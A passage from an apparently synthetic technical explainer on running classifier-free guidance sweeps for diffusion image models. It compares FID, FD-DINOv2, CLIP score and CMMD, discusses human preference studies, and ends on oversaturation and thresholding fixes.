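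The two kinds of scale are also easy to confuse when one paper quotes another. In their COCO comparison, Rombach and colleagues list GLIDE's FID of 12.24 with a guidance scale of 3, but GLIDE's own paper gives 1.5 for that result, and the raters chose 3.0. Someone who saw only the later table would conclude that GLIDE's best FID and the images raters liked best came from the same scale.

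## Running a guidance sweep

Many published guidance scales, like Stable Diffusion's 7.5, are given without a reason, and anyone who wants to justify a value may have to run a guidance sweep. This means choosing a grid of scales, generating images for the same prompts at each one with all other settings fixed, computing CLIP score and FID for each set, and plotting the results with error bars. Nearly every step involves a choice that shifts the curve, sometimes by more than the difference between two neighbouring scales.

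### Fix everything except the scale

A guidance sweep has to keep the model version, sampler, number of steps, prompts and each image's starting noise the same while the guidance scale w changes. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, did this for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using its released sampler and step count. The first image at w = 3 starts from the same noise as the first image at w = 4, so comparing their scores cancels out much of the random variation.

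An example in Hugging Face's evaluation guide gives an idea of how large that luck can be. Stable Diffusion v1-4 scores 35.7 on six prompts in one run and 34.9 on the same six in another, with only the noise changed. Version v1-5 then scores 36.2. The example code sets the random seed once, before the second v1-4 run, and the random number generator has moved on by the time v1-5 starts, so the two versions get different noise. A loop over guidance scales has to reset the seed before each scale. (Hugging Face does warn that six prompts are far too few.)

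The guide also recommends averaging results over several seeds and step counts. Averaging over seeds is sensible, but averaging over step counts gives results for a setting that nobody uses. Each curve is specific to its sampler and step count, since DDIM and DDPM narrow the spread of images by different amounts at the same scale. It is better to fix the number of steps than the number of network passes. Guidance doubles the passes per step, so with a fixed number of passes, w = 1 would get twice as many steps as the other scales.

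Some sampler settings are easy to overlook. In *simple diffusion*, Hoogeboom, Heek and Salimans (2023) describe a text-to-image model that generates the full-size image in one stage. Their DDPM sampler has a setting between 0 and 1 for how much fresh noise it adds at each step. They used 0.2 everywhere except for FID on COCO, where they used 1.0, so those FID scores come from a noisier sampler than their other results. They also found that the noise schedule, which sets how much noise the image contains at each step, affects how much guidance works well. Schedules shifted towards more noise worked only with a little guidance.

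The sweep's results also depend on the input for the "unconditional" estimate. Jiang and Ma used an empty prompt, which is the usual choice. Many users instead put a negative prompt there, a list of things they don't want to see. This changes the direction of the guidance, so a curve made with empty prompts may not apply to their images.

### Choose a grid that is dense near 1

FID usually reaches its minimum at a low guidance scale and changes quickly near that minimum. Hoogeboom and colleagues tested eight scales on ImageNet, six of them below 2. They computed FID twice for the same generated images, once against ImageNet's training images and once against held-out ones. Seven of the eight scales appear here for two image sizes.

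| Guidance scale w | 256 × 256, training images | 256 × 256, held-out images | 512 × 512, training images | 512 × 512, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.77 | 3.75 | 3.54 | 4.53 |
| 1.05 | 2.46 | 3.80 | 3.14 | 4.43 |
| 1.10 | 2.44 | 4.08 | 3.02 | 4.60 |
| 1.20 | 2.96 | 5.10 | 3.33 | 5.43 |
| 1.40 | 4.69 | 7.50 | 4.97 | 7.89 |
| 2.00 | 9.59 | 13.44 | 9.68 | 13.68 |
| 3.00 | 13.61 | 18.00 | 13.79 | 18.42 |

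A grid of whole numbers would have shown FID getting worse from the start and missed the small improvement near 1. The best scale also depends on which real images are used to compute FID. At 256 × 256 it is 1.10 against the training images and 1.00, which means no guidance, against the held-out ones. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but overfitting is a plausible reason, since its larger models tended to improve on the training images without improving on the held-out ones. Hoogeboom and colleagues describe the noise schedule used for these results as quite sensitive to guidance, so other models may reach their lowest FID further from 1.

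The grid can be sparse above w = 5. In Backour and colleagues' sweep, FID rose by 7.2 points between w = 1.6 and w = 4.5, but by only 2.7 more between w = 4.5 and w = 11.5. A reasonable grid is 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5, 7.5, 10 and 15, plus the model's published scale if it isn't among them.

*Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (2026) covers only the scales 3, 5, 7 and 9 for the same Stable Diffusion model. That is enough for its purpose of comparing ordinary guidance with a version that limits how far each step can push the image. But Backour and colleagues found the best FID at 1.6, so a sweep starting at 3 could only have shown the rising part of the curve.

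### Why FID-10K and FID-30K are not comparable

The number in a label such as FID-10K is the number of generated images. FID is higher on average with fewer images, even for the same model. This is a bias, so averaging repeated measurements doesn't remove it.

The one-feature version of the formula, (m − m′)² + (s − s′)², shows why a finite sample raises FID. The mean m of N generated images misses the model's true mean by a random error. The error is as likely to be positive as negative, but FID squares it, so on average it adds s²/N to the score. Each of Inception-v3's 2,048 features adds a term like this, and errors in the covariance matrix add more.

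Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derived the general form:

FID from N images ≈ FID from unlimited images + K/N

In tests with several GANs, an older type of image generator, Chong and Forsyth found that FID followed a straight line when plotted against 1/N, where N is the number of images used to compute it. The slope, K, differed for each model. They also trained two networks with the same architecture and found that which one had the better FID depended on N. So comparing models by FID can rank them wrongly even when both are scored with FID-10K.

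The bias can be large. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (Crowson, Baumann et al., 2024) reports an FID of 8.48 from 5,000 images and 5.23 from 50,000 for one model of faces. A line through those two points has K ≈ 18,000, which would put the same model at about 6.7 with 10,000 images and 5.5 with 30,000. By this estimate, FID-10K and FID-30K would differ by about 1.2 points for the same model, so Imagen's headline FID-30K shouldn't be compared directly with its FID-10K curves.

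Using the same N at every scale removes most of the problem within one sweep, but perhaps not all of it. The s²/N term is larger when the images vary more, and they vary most at low scales. Too small a sample should therefore inflate FID most at low scales and make the minimum appear at too high a scale. The formula implies this effect, but its size is unknown because Chong and Forsyth compared models rather than guidance scales.

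They remedy this by extrapolating. They generated 50,000 images, computed FID for 15 sample sizes from 5,000 upwards, fitted a straight line against 1/N and took its value at 1/N = 0. To check the method, they used 50,000 images to accurately predict the FID from 100,000. Extrapolating this way for a grid of 13 scales takes 650,000 images. A plan that needs fewer images is to run the whole grid with 10,000 per scale, then repeat the few interesting scales with 50,000 and plot the two sets as separate curves.

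CLIP score, being a plain average, has no such bias. More images only make it less noisy.

### Resizing, cropping and file format

Before Inception-v3 can process an image, a program must resize it to 299 × 299 pixels. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that common programs do this differently enough to change FID. To avoid artefacts when shrinking an image, a program should compute each new pixel from a region of the original that grows with the amount of shrinking. The Python image library PIL does this. The FID programs for TensorFlow and PyTorch used a filter of fixed width, which skips many original pixels and causes aliasing (jagged edges and false patterns).

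Aliasing occurs when images are shrunk, so it affects images generated at 512 or 1,024 pixels more than GLIDE's 256-pixel images, which have to be enlarged. File format also affects FID. Parmar and colleagues found that when the real images were saved as JPEGs, compressing the generated images too could improve FID, even though compression only removes information. They released a program, clean-fid, that resizes both sets of images consistently and without aliasing.

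Using one program for the whole sweep makes the points comparable, but the curve may still have the wrong shape. Aliasing affects sharp edges and fine detail, and strong guidance tends to increase contrast, so a poor resizer could add more to FID at high scales than at low ones. Parmar and colleagues tested GANs and did not settle whether this happens.

Cropping is a separate choice. COCO photographs vary in shape, and GLIDE's central square crop cuts off the edges of the scene. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* describes resizing the photographs directly to 299 × 299, which squashes any that aren't square. It computed FID with TorchMetrics, using 5,000 COCO photographs as the real images, and warns against mixing the results with clean-fid figures.

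### The CLIP model and its scale

Backour and colleagues and *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* leave the cosine unscaled, while GLIDE multiplies it by 100, which changes only the scale of the axis. Changing the CLIP model matters more, because two models may give different measures of how much an image improves between w = 3 and w = 5. GLIDE's curve used ViT-B/16 and the flow-matching sweep used the coarser ViT-B/32, so their CLIP scores don't belong on one plot even after rescaling.

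Scoring every image with two CLIP models takes little compute. If one curve levels off at a guidance scale of 4 and the other at 8, the levelling off is due more to the CLIP models than to the images.

Real photographs also provide a reference score. Jiang and Ma used their CLIP model to score COCO photographs against the photographs' captions and got 30.57 on the 0–100 scale. Those captions describe the photographs correctly, so a generated set that scores higher with the same model probably doesn't match its prompts better than the photographs match their captions. Its images may instead contain less clutter or more typical versions of the objects. Gains above 30.57 are therefore weak evidence for a higher guidance scale.

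### The evaluation set can decide the scale

A well-documented case comes from weather forecasting. In *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to predict radar images of rain over Germany up to 30 minutes ahead. The model is conditioned on satellite images instead of a prompt and uses the usual guidance formula.

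They ran the model at scales of 1, 2 and 4 on two test sets, each with 122,644 sequences from 2020. One was a random sample. In the other, sequences with more rain were more likely to be included. Forecasting researchers often select data this way because heavy rain is rare and matters most.

| Measure | Test set | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast ÷ observed area, light rain or heavier | Representative | 1.54 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
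| Forecast ÷ observed area, light rain or heavier | Rain-heavy | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Forecast ÷ observed area, moderate rain or heavier | Representative | 0.75 | 1.69 | 3.76 |
| Forecast ÷ observed area, moderate rain or heavier | Rain-heavy | 0.25 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| Forecast error (lower is better) | Representative | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Forecast error (lower is better) | Rain-heavy | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.45 |

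The ideal ratio is 1. On the rain-heavy set, the model seems to predict too little rain and guidance seems to correct this, so a developer would choose w = 4. On the representative set, the same model already predicts too much light rain without guidance, and at w = 4 it predicts moderate rain over almost four times the area where it fell. The results on this set favour w = 1, although its advantage over w = 2 in forecast error is small compared with the uncertainty.

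On the rain-heavy set, w = 4 wasn't best on every score. For the heaviest rain, the ratio jumped from 0.71 at w = 2 to 2.25 at w = 4. Even on the representative set, a popular measure of how well forecast and observed rain overlap rose with guidance for light rain, so a good test set didn't help a developer who looked only at that score.

Metzl and colleagues corrected for the selection by weighting each rain-heavy sequence by the inverse of its probability of being selected. The weighted scores agreed with those from the representative set. This correction works only if every kind of case had some chance of being selected.

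Metzl and colleagues selected cases by their outcome, whereas COCO's bias comes from prompts that ask for different things than prompts in typical use. The rainfall result therefore doesn't predict whether COCO favours too high or too low a scale. In both cases, though, reweighting can repair the bias only if the sample contains enough of the underrepresented cases. Giving more weight to some COCO captions can increase the share of street scenes, but it can't make up for having hardly any watercolour dragons.

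FID against COCO photographs is close to useless for art, because a scale that made paintings look more like photographs would improve it. A little guidance may be enough to show a bus next to a building, but a prompt with ten details could need more. If so, the CLIP score on COCO would level off at a scale too low for long prompts. OpenAI's CLIP models also take at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so the score can't cover all of a very long prompt.

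No one seems to have published a test of how well a guidance scale chosen on COCO works for art or long prompts. Anyone using such prompts could run a second, smaller sweep on a few hundred of them, compute only the CLIP score, and check whether it levels off at about the same scale as on COCO.

### Plotting and reading the curve

The usual plot has CLIP score on the horizontal axis and FID on the vertical axis, with each point labeled with its guidance scale. Repeating the sweep with fresh starting noise can provide error bars for FID. In Chong and Forsyth's 50 repeats with 50,000 images, the standard deviation was only 0.04 to 0.06 points. Such small error bars can mislead because they leave out the bias from sample size, which is about the same in every repeat.

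For CLIP score, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of images. If the scores are cosines with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error is about 0.001 with 1,000 images and 0.0002 with 30,000. When two scales share prompts and noise, it is better to subtract the scores within each pair of images and compute the standard error of those differences, which is normally smaller.

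These are some of the points from Backour and colleagues' sweep of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Guidance scale w | CLIP score (cosine) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.2613 | 13.40 |
| 2.4 | 0.2680 | 15.60 |
| 3.5 | 0.2708 | 18.88 |
| 4.5 | 0.2715 | 20.58 |
| 11.5 | 0.2740 | 23.26 |

As the guidance scale increases, FID usually falls before it rises, as it did in Ho and Salimans's ImageNet sweeps. A developer can discard the scales below the FID minimum, here 1.6, because the scale at the minimum has both a lower FID and a higher CLIP score. If CLIP score peaks and then declines while FID keeps rising, the developer can also discard the scales beyond the peak, because they are worse than the peak on both measures.

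The initial fall in FID is common but not universal. Hoogeboom and colleagues' ImageNet model for 128 × 128 images had its best FID without guidance, whether measured against training or held-out images. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) compares generators that produce different compressed representations of an image, including features from DINOv2 and MAE, two networks trained on images without labels. Guidance only made FID worse with DINOv2 features, while FID was best at a scale of 2 with MAE features. When FID is lowest without guidance, at w = 1, there are no lower scales to discard.

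One can rank two models by comparing their FID at the same CLIP score, as the Imagen team's curves allowed. If the two models' curves cross, the ranking depends on how closely the user wants images to match their prompts.

The curve doesn't identify a best scale in the range that remains. In the table, moving from 1.6 to 2.4 raises the CLIP score by 0.0030 for each point that FID worsens. The gain falls to 0.0004 per point between 3.5 and 4.5, then rises to 0.0009 between 4.5 and 11.5 because FID worsens more slowly there, so the drop alone isn't enough reason to stop. A developer has to decide how much worse an FID to accept for a higher CLIP score.

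### What a report should state

Others can reproduce a curve, or compare their own with it, only if the report gives:

- the exact model version, and whether no guidance is w = 1 or w = 0
- the sampler, the number of steps, the noise settings and any limit on pixel values
- the text used for the unconditional estimate, if it isn't empty
- the source and number of the prompts, how the researchers selected them, and whether all scales shared the same starting noise
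- every scale tested, and for a model with several stages, the scale in each one
- the number of generated images and of real images behind each FID, and which real images they were
- the size of the generated images, the cropping, the resizing method and the file format
- the program and version used for FID
- the CLIP model, any multiplier, what happens to prompts that are too long, and the score of real photographs with their own captions
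- the CLIP score and FID at every scale as numbers, with error bars and the method behind them
- the scale and sampler settings used for the example pictures, if they differ from those behind the curve

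## Choosing a point when the metrics disagree

A guidance sweep rules out some scales and leaves a range where a better CLIP score comes with a worse FID. Where that range starts depends on which measures are plotted. The sweep of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by Backour and colleagues is a good example because they scored the same images on several other measures and then asked people which images they liked.

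### One sweep, six best scales

The sweep covered 42 scales between 1 and 14, with steps of 0.1 near each measure's best value. At each scale, the model generated 10,000 images of 480 × 480 pixels from COCO captions. Besides FID and CLIP score, Backour and colleagues computed FD-DINOv2, which applies the FID formula to features from DINOv2 instead of Inception-v3. They also computed precision with both sets of features.

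| Guidance scale w | Best for | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Precision, DINOv2 | Precision, Inception | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (none) | Recall, Inception | 21.20 | 388.5 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.2409 |
| 1.6 | FID | 13.40 | 251.4 | 0.665 | 0.623 | 0.2613 |
| 2.4 | FD-DINOv2 | 15.60 | 227.1 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.2680 |
| 3.5 | Precision, Inception | 18.88 | 233.1 | 0.740 | 0.694 | 0.2708 |
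| 4.1 | Precision, DINOv2 | 20.10 | 239.4 | 0.751 | 0.686 | 0.2714 |
| 4.5 (published) | none | 20.58 | 242.4 | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.2715 |
| 11.5 | CLIP score | 23.26 | 280.5 | 0.722 | 0.614 | 0.2740 |

The published scale, 4.5, isn't the best on any of these measures. The largest gain comes from moving from no guidance to 1.6, which raises CLIP score by 0.0204 and improves FID by 7.80. Moving from 1.6 to 4.5 raises CLIP score by another 0.0102, and moving from 4.5 to 11.5 adds only 0.0025. FID gets worse at both of these later steps.

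This time, CLIP score peaked at a scale of 11.5, below the sweep's maximum of 14. A developer who maximised it would still choose more than twice the published scale, and the score would improve only in the third decimal place.

Backour and colleagues give no error bars for FID, FD-DINOv2 or CLIP score, so small differences in the table may be noise. They also tested a guidance scale of 4.14, which is practically the same as 4.1. DINOv2 precision was 0.748 at 4.14 and 0.751 at 4.1. That difference is nearly half the difference between 4.1 and 4.5, so the sweep locates the precision peak only roughly.

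A guidance scale of 1.6 is Pareto-efficient on FID and CLIP score because it has the lowest FID in the sweep. It is no longer Pareto-efficient when FD-DINOv2 replaces FID on the same images. A scale of 2.4 has a better FD-DINOv2 (227.1 versus 251.4) and a better CLIP score (0.2680 versus 0.2613). Scales of 3.5, 4.1 and 4.5 also beat 1.6 on both metrics. With FD-DINOv2, the range worth considering begins at 2.4.

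The published scale, 4.5, also looks much better when judged by FD-DINOv2. Its FID is 54% above the lowest value in the sweep, while its FD-DINOv2 is 7% above the lowest. Percentages of two different distances are only roughly comparable, but a developer would probably reject 4.5 based on FID and might well accept it based on FD-DINOv2.

### What people preferred

Backour and colleagues then ran a blind study, which they call informal, of seven settings. Three were constant scales of 1.6, 2.4 and 4.14. The 4.14 comes from their rule for matching the variance of the model's predictions to that of real images. The other four settings varied the scale during sampling. They left out the published 4.5 because it was so close to 4.14.

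In each trial, a rater saw a COCO caption and two images that the model had generated for it from the same starting noise, at two of the seven settings. The rater picked the better image or called a tie. Forty-one people cast 1,458 votes. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each setting a strength so that the differences in strength best fit the wins and losses, and reported the strengths on the Elo scale with an average of 1,000. They also gave the same kind of trial to Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic AI model, and kept its 2,500 votes separate.

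| Guidance scale w | How the researchers chose it | Rating from people | Rating from Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Lowest FID | 874 ± 44 | 703 ± 35 |
| 2.4 | Lowest FD-DINOv2 | 985 ± 40 | 982 ± 25 |
| 4.14 | Their variance rule | 1048 ± 36 | 1148 ± 25 |

The ± figures are 95% intervals. The scale with the lowest FID received the lowest rating of all seven settings, and its interval is well below the other two. In direct comparisons, with ties counted as half a win, a scale of 4.14 beat it 75% of the time and 2.4 beat it 63%.

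The case for 4.14 over 2.4 is weaker. Their intervals overlap slightly, and a 63-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected win rate of only about 59%. In the 67 comparisons between them, 4.14 won 68%, but the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

The researchers also had a stake in the result, since one of the three scales came from their own method. They excluded their own votes, but they recruited unpaid volunteers by sharing a link with their research group, friends and an online community of AI developers, and identified voters only by the names they typed in. The AI model's agreement is reassuring but weak as independent evidence, because automated judges can be biased too.

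The vote included no constant scale above 4.14, so it can't show whether people would have liked 6 even better, or at what point they would have begun to dislike the effects of strong guidance. It is fairly good evidence that, for this model, the scale with the lowest FID is too low for people who judge images one pair at a time. In GLIDE's vote, raters also preferred a higher scale, choosing 3.0 when FID was best at 1.5.

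### Inception features

FID is lowest at such a low scale partly because of the network that supplies its features. FD-DINOv2 uses the same formula on the same images and differs only in that network, but its best scale in the sweep is 2.4, compared with 1.6 for FID.

There is good evidence that the DINOv2 features are better. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 paid participants. Participants saw one image at a time, either a training photograph or the output of one of 41 generators, and decided whether it was real. A generator's images counted as more realistic the more often participants judged them to be real.

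Diffusion models fooled people more often than any other type of generator on three of the four datasets, yet GANs often had better FIDs. None of the common measures computed with Inception features correlated strongly with people's error rates, except on CIFAR10, a dataset of very small images. The Fréchet distance did correlate strongly with those error rates when it was computed with DINOv2 features.

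Stein and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image affected the distance. With Inception features, the distance for photographs of faces depended mostly on areas outside the face. For photographs of bedrooms, it depended mainly on a single object, which fits Inception's training as a classifier. With DINOv2 features, the distance depended on the important objects and the overall structure of the scene.

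None of the 41 generators worked from captions, and the study mostly compared different models rather than guidance scales. It supports using DINOv2 features in a sweep, but it doesn't establish that people would choose the scale with the lowest FD-DINOv2. In the vote on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, people probably chose a different scale.

### The Gaussian assumption

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) presents a constructed example in which FID's assumption of Gaussian (bell-shaped) features fails badly. The paper's supplementary material gives the details.

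The example compares a round, two-dimensional bell curve that has variance σ² in each direction with an equal mixture of four smaller bell curves centred at (λ, 0), (0, λ), (−λ, 0) and (0, −λ). The spread of the centres contributes λ²/2 to the mixture's variance in each direction, so if each small curve has variance σ² − λ²/2, the mixture has the same mean and covariance as the original. As λ grows, the mixture separates into four clusters, but the Fréchet distance between the two distributions remains exactly 0.

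Real features aren't normally distributed either. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three statistical tests to the Inception features of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three rejected normality. This is expected, since a network that separates 1,000 categories should produce clusters. But with so many images, such tests reject normality even when the departure from it is harmless, so they don't show how much the assumption distorts FID.

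FID can disagree with human raters about which images are better. Jayasumana and colleagues compared two versions of Muse, a text-to-image model that refines an image over several rounds. One ran all 24 rounds of the base model and all 8 of the upsampler, and the other stopped after 20 and 3. On 1,633 prompts, raters preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons and the shortened one in 6.9%. The shortened version nevertheless had the better (lower) FID on COCO, 18.42 compared with 21.40.

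The Gaussian assumption doesn't seem to be the main problem here. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which uses Inception features but doesn't assume they are Gaussian, also ranked the shortened version first. Stein and colleagues similarly found that, with any given feature network, the Fréchet distance and a kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically. KID can also miss some differences in shape, so this isn't a clean test, but both results suggest that the problem lies more in the features than in the formula. The assumption also doesn't obviously explain why FID favours low scales over high ones.

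Another of the Muse experiments may bear more directly on guidance. Muse decodes each image from a grid of codes, and Jayasumana and colleagues gave each code a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. The images became visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. Images made with little guidance tend to have malformed objects and muddled detail. If FID penalises such faults too lightly, it will be lowest at a guidance scale where people still notice them. Nobody has tested this explanation on images from a guidance sweep.

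### The reward for matching COCO's spread

FID is also lower when a set of images is as varied as the COCO photographs, which are everyday pictures with awkward framing and cluttered backgrounds. Guidance reduces variety, so it can raise FID even if every image gets better.

In the one-feature version of the formula, a difference in spread adds (s − s′)² to the distance, where s and s′ are the standard deviations of the photographs and the generated images. Suppose the photographs have a standard deviation of 1. If guidance reduces the standard deviation of the generated images from 0.9 to 0.7, the penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.09, even though the average image hasn't changed. Because the difference is squared, small losses of variety barely raise the distance, but it grows quickly as the losses increase.

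This reason also applies to FD-DINOv2 and may help explain why its best scale, 2.4, is still below the raters' favourite. Whether this counts as a fault depends on the developer, who has reason to care about the spread if they need many different images but may not if they need one attractive picture.

Comparisons between models also suggest that FID on COCO is a poor guide to which images people like. *SDXL* (2023), the paper on a later version of Stable Diffusion, plots CLIP score against FID over a range of guidance scales for SDXL and two of its predecessors. SDXL had the worst FID of the three and only a slightly better CLIP score. The paper treats this as a problem with FID, citing Kirstain and colleagues, who collected people's choices between generated images for their Pick-a-Pic dataset and found that better FIDs on COCO tended to go with less attractive pictures.

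Developers have an interest in doubting a measure on which their new model does badly, but there is also independent evidence for such doubts. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic measures with human ratings for 26 models and found generally weak correlations, particularly for photorealism and aesthetics. The automatic measures included CLIP score, so replacing FID would fix only part of the problem.

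### CMMD

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a replacement called CMMD (CLIP Maximum Mean Discrepancy), which changes both the features and the formula. It takes image features from CLIP and compares them in pairs:

CMMD = 1000 × (average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y))

Here x and x′ are the features of two different real images, and y and y′ those of two different generated images. The function k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/200) is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two sets have the same distribution, a real and a generated image are on average as similar as two images from the same set, and the terms cancel. CMMD also gets worse when the generated images lose variety, because they then resemble each other too closely and the second term grows.

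In the Muse experiment, CMMD agreed with the raters, at 0.721 for the full version, 0.951 for the shortened one and 1.190 for the images with random codes. It also has no bias from sample size. In a test with Stable Diffusion, FID needed more than 20,000 images to settle, while CMMD gave consistent values with far fewer. This would considerably reduce the compute needed for a sweep over a dozen scales.

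Some papers, such as *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), now report CMMD alongside FID and CLIP score. *M3-Score* (2026) points out that CLIP was trained on ordinary pictures and lacks the specialised knowledge needed to judge anatomical detail in medical images.

Another drawback of CMMD is that it depends on CLIP, as CLIP score does, so a weakness in CLIP could distort both axes when the two are plotted against each other to choose a guidance scale. FD-DINOv2 avoids this problem. Backour and colleagues didn't compute CMMD, so we don't know which guidance scale would give the best value for their images.

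### Why keep a distance to real images at all

Distances such as FID are still useful when people's preferences are what matters, because they can reflect a lack of variety that raters miss. A rater who sees one or two images at a time can't tell that a model generates nearly the same picture whenever someone asks for a bus.

Stein and colleagues generated ImageNet images with DiT, a diffusion model, at guidance scales of 1.5 and 4. People mistook the images at 4 for real photographs more often, but the images within each category were much less varied and FD-DINOv2 was worse. *SDXS* (2024) calls FID a poor indicator of image quality because the diversity of the samples affects it so strongly. That sensitivity is the best reason to keep FID for choosing a guidance scale, as long as nobody reads it as a measure of quality alone.

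FID can be a poor guide to variety. In Stein and colleagues' study, GigaGAN matched the variety of its training images less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID. FD-DINOv2 tracked variety more sensibly, but like FID it gave more weight to realism, and DiT still scored very well at a guidance scale of 4.

The choice of features can even change whether variety appears to fall. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, recall fell from 0.612 without guidance to 0.461 at the published scale when measured with Inception features, but rose from 0.524 to 0.555 with DINOv2 features. A likely reason is that recall also depends on realism, because badly formed images may lie too far from the real ones to cover them. The images also came from 10,000 different captions, so neither recall figure directly measures how much the images for one prompt differ.

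FD-DINOv2 therefore seems the better choice for the vertical axis of a new sweep. FID is still worth computing for comparison with older results, since many papers report only that metric.

### Four ways to pick a point

The simplest rule is to take the scale with the lowest distance. According to Backour and colleagues, NVIDIA chose the scales for its EDM2 image models this way, using FID for one set and FD-DINOv2 for another. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the rule gives 1.6 or 2.4, depending on the distance used. It is easy to repeat and requires no subjective judgment, but it doesn't use CLIP score, and with FID it gives the scale that raters liked least.

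Another option is to set a limit on FID and take the highest CLIP score within it. The limit then largely determines the guidance scale. Among the scales in the table, a limit of 15 gives a scale of 1.6, 16 gives 2.4, 20 gives 3.5 and 25 gives 11.5. An absolute limit also can't carry over from one study to another, because FID changes with the number of images and the resizing method.

A relative limit avoids that problem, but the choice of scale still depends on the features used to compute the distance. If a developer accepts a distance up to 10% above the lowest, the FID limit is 14.74, and 1.6 is the only scale in the table that meets it. With FD-DINOv2, the limit is 249.8, which allows the published scale of 4.5. A developer could instead require that FID be no worse than without guidance. That limit is 21.20 and also gives 4.5. It is less arbitrary than a round number, but there is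 no particular reason why the unguided model should set the standard.

A developer can also look for a bend, the point after which further gains in CLIP score come with much larger increases in distance, measured by FID or FD-DINOv2. To calculate where it is, the developer can rescale CLIP score and distance to run from 0 to 1 between the two ends of the efficient range, then find where the rescaled CLIP score exceeds the rescaled distance by the most. With FID, the difference is 0.30 at a guidance scale of 2.4, 0.19 at 3.5 and 0.07 at 4.5, so the bend is at 2.4. With FD-DINOv2, the difference is 0.35 at 3.5, 0.34 at 4.1 and 0.30 at 4.5. This puts the bend at 3.5, but the differences are so similar that the choice among these three scales is close to arbitrary.

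The position of a bend also depends on where the plot begins and ends. If a developer plots CLIP score against the guidance scale itself and applies the same calculation, the bend is at 2.4 when the plot starts at 1 and at 3.5 when it starts at 1.6. Extending a sweep in either direction can therefore change the recommended scale without adding any information about the images people would use.

The remaining method is to look at the images. Backour and colleagues suspect that developers choose most published scales this way, since the values rarely come with an explanation and, in the researchers' tests, didn't match the scale that scored best on any measure.

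| Rule | Scale using FID | Scale using FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest distance | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Highest CLIP score with the distance within 10% of the lowest | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Bend in the trade-off curve | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The raters' votes and the published scale aren't based on FID or FD-DINOv2. The raters' favourite of the three constant scales was 4.14, and the published scale is 4.5. Every rule gives a higher scale with FD-DINOv2 than with FID, which brings it closer to both figures. DINOv2 precision peaks at 4.1, close to the raters' favourite, but that isn't enough reason to choose the scale by precision. Stein and colleagues found that high precision didn't consistently go with images that people took for real, so the match may be a coincidence.

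The curve can narrow the choice to a few scales, here perhaps 2.4, 3.5, 4.5 and 6, for people to compare blind. This comparison is needed because none of the calculations can measure how much variety a user would give up for a closer match to the prompt. Raters should see several images per prompt side by side so that they can notice repetition.

Comparing neighbouring scales takes many votes. When two settings are almost equally good, the standard error of one setting's share of the votes is about 0.5/√n for n comparisons. With 67 comparisons per pair, as in the study of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. To distinguish a 55% preference from an even split, a developer would need about 400 comparisons per pair.

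## Oversaturated images: cause, check and correction

At high guidance scales, images have overly strong colours, harsh contrast and bright areas that lose their detail. People notice this at once, but the trade-off curve largely misses it because FID also depends on other factors and CLIP score often doesn't change at all. A developer can easily measure colour separately, and several changes to the guidance formula reduce the fault enough to make higher scales usable.

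### Predicted pixels outside the range of real ones

Imagen's training images had pixel values between −1 and 1. At every step, the sampler can turn the network's noise estimate into a prediction of the finished image, which should stay within the same range. Saharia and colleagues found that large guidance scales push the prediction outside that range.

The guidance formula works on predicted pixels exactly as it does on noise estimates. Suppose w = 7.5 and the model predicts 0.5 for one pixel without the prompt and 0.7 with it. For a second pixel, it predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it.

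- First pixel: 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.0
- Second pixel: 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95

The first value is twice the brightest value in any training image. The sampler doesn't jump straight to this prediction, but it moves part of the way. In the form that Backour and colleagues use, a DDIM step is

next image = (σ′/σ) × current image + (1 − σ′/σ) × guided prediction

where σ is the strength of the noise before the step and σ′ its strength afterwards. If a step halves the noise, half of the next image comes from the guided prediction, including half of that 2.0. The network then has to denoise an image unlike the noisy images it had in training, and guidance extrapolates again from the result. Saharia and colleagues call this a mismatch between training and sampling. They found that it produces unnatural images and sometimes makes the sampling diverge altogether.

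### Clipping and dynamic thresholding

One remedy is to clip the prediction at every step, setting values above 1 to 1 and values below −1 to −1. Saharia and colleagues call this static thresholding. Some earlier samplers did it, and without it Imagen could produce blank images at large guidance scales. But clipping only limits the brightest and darkest values, so a pixel that should be much brighter than its neighbour can end up almost the same brightness.

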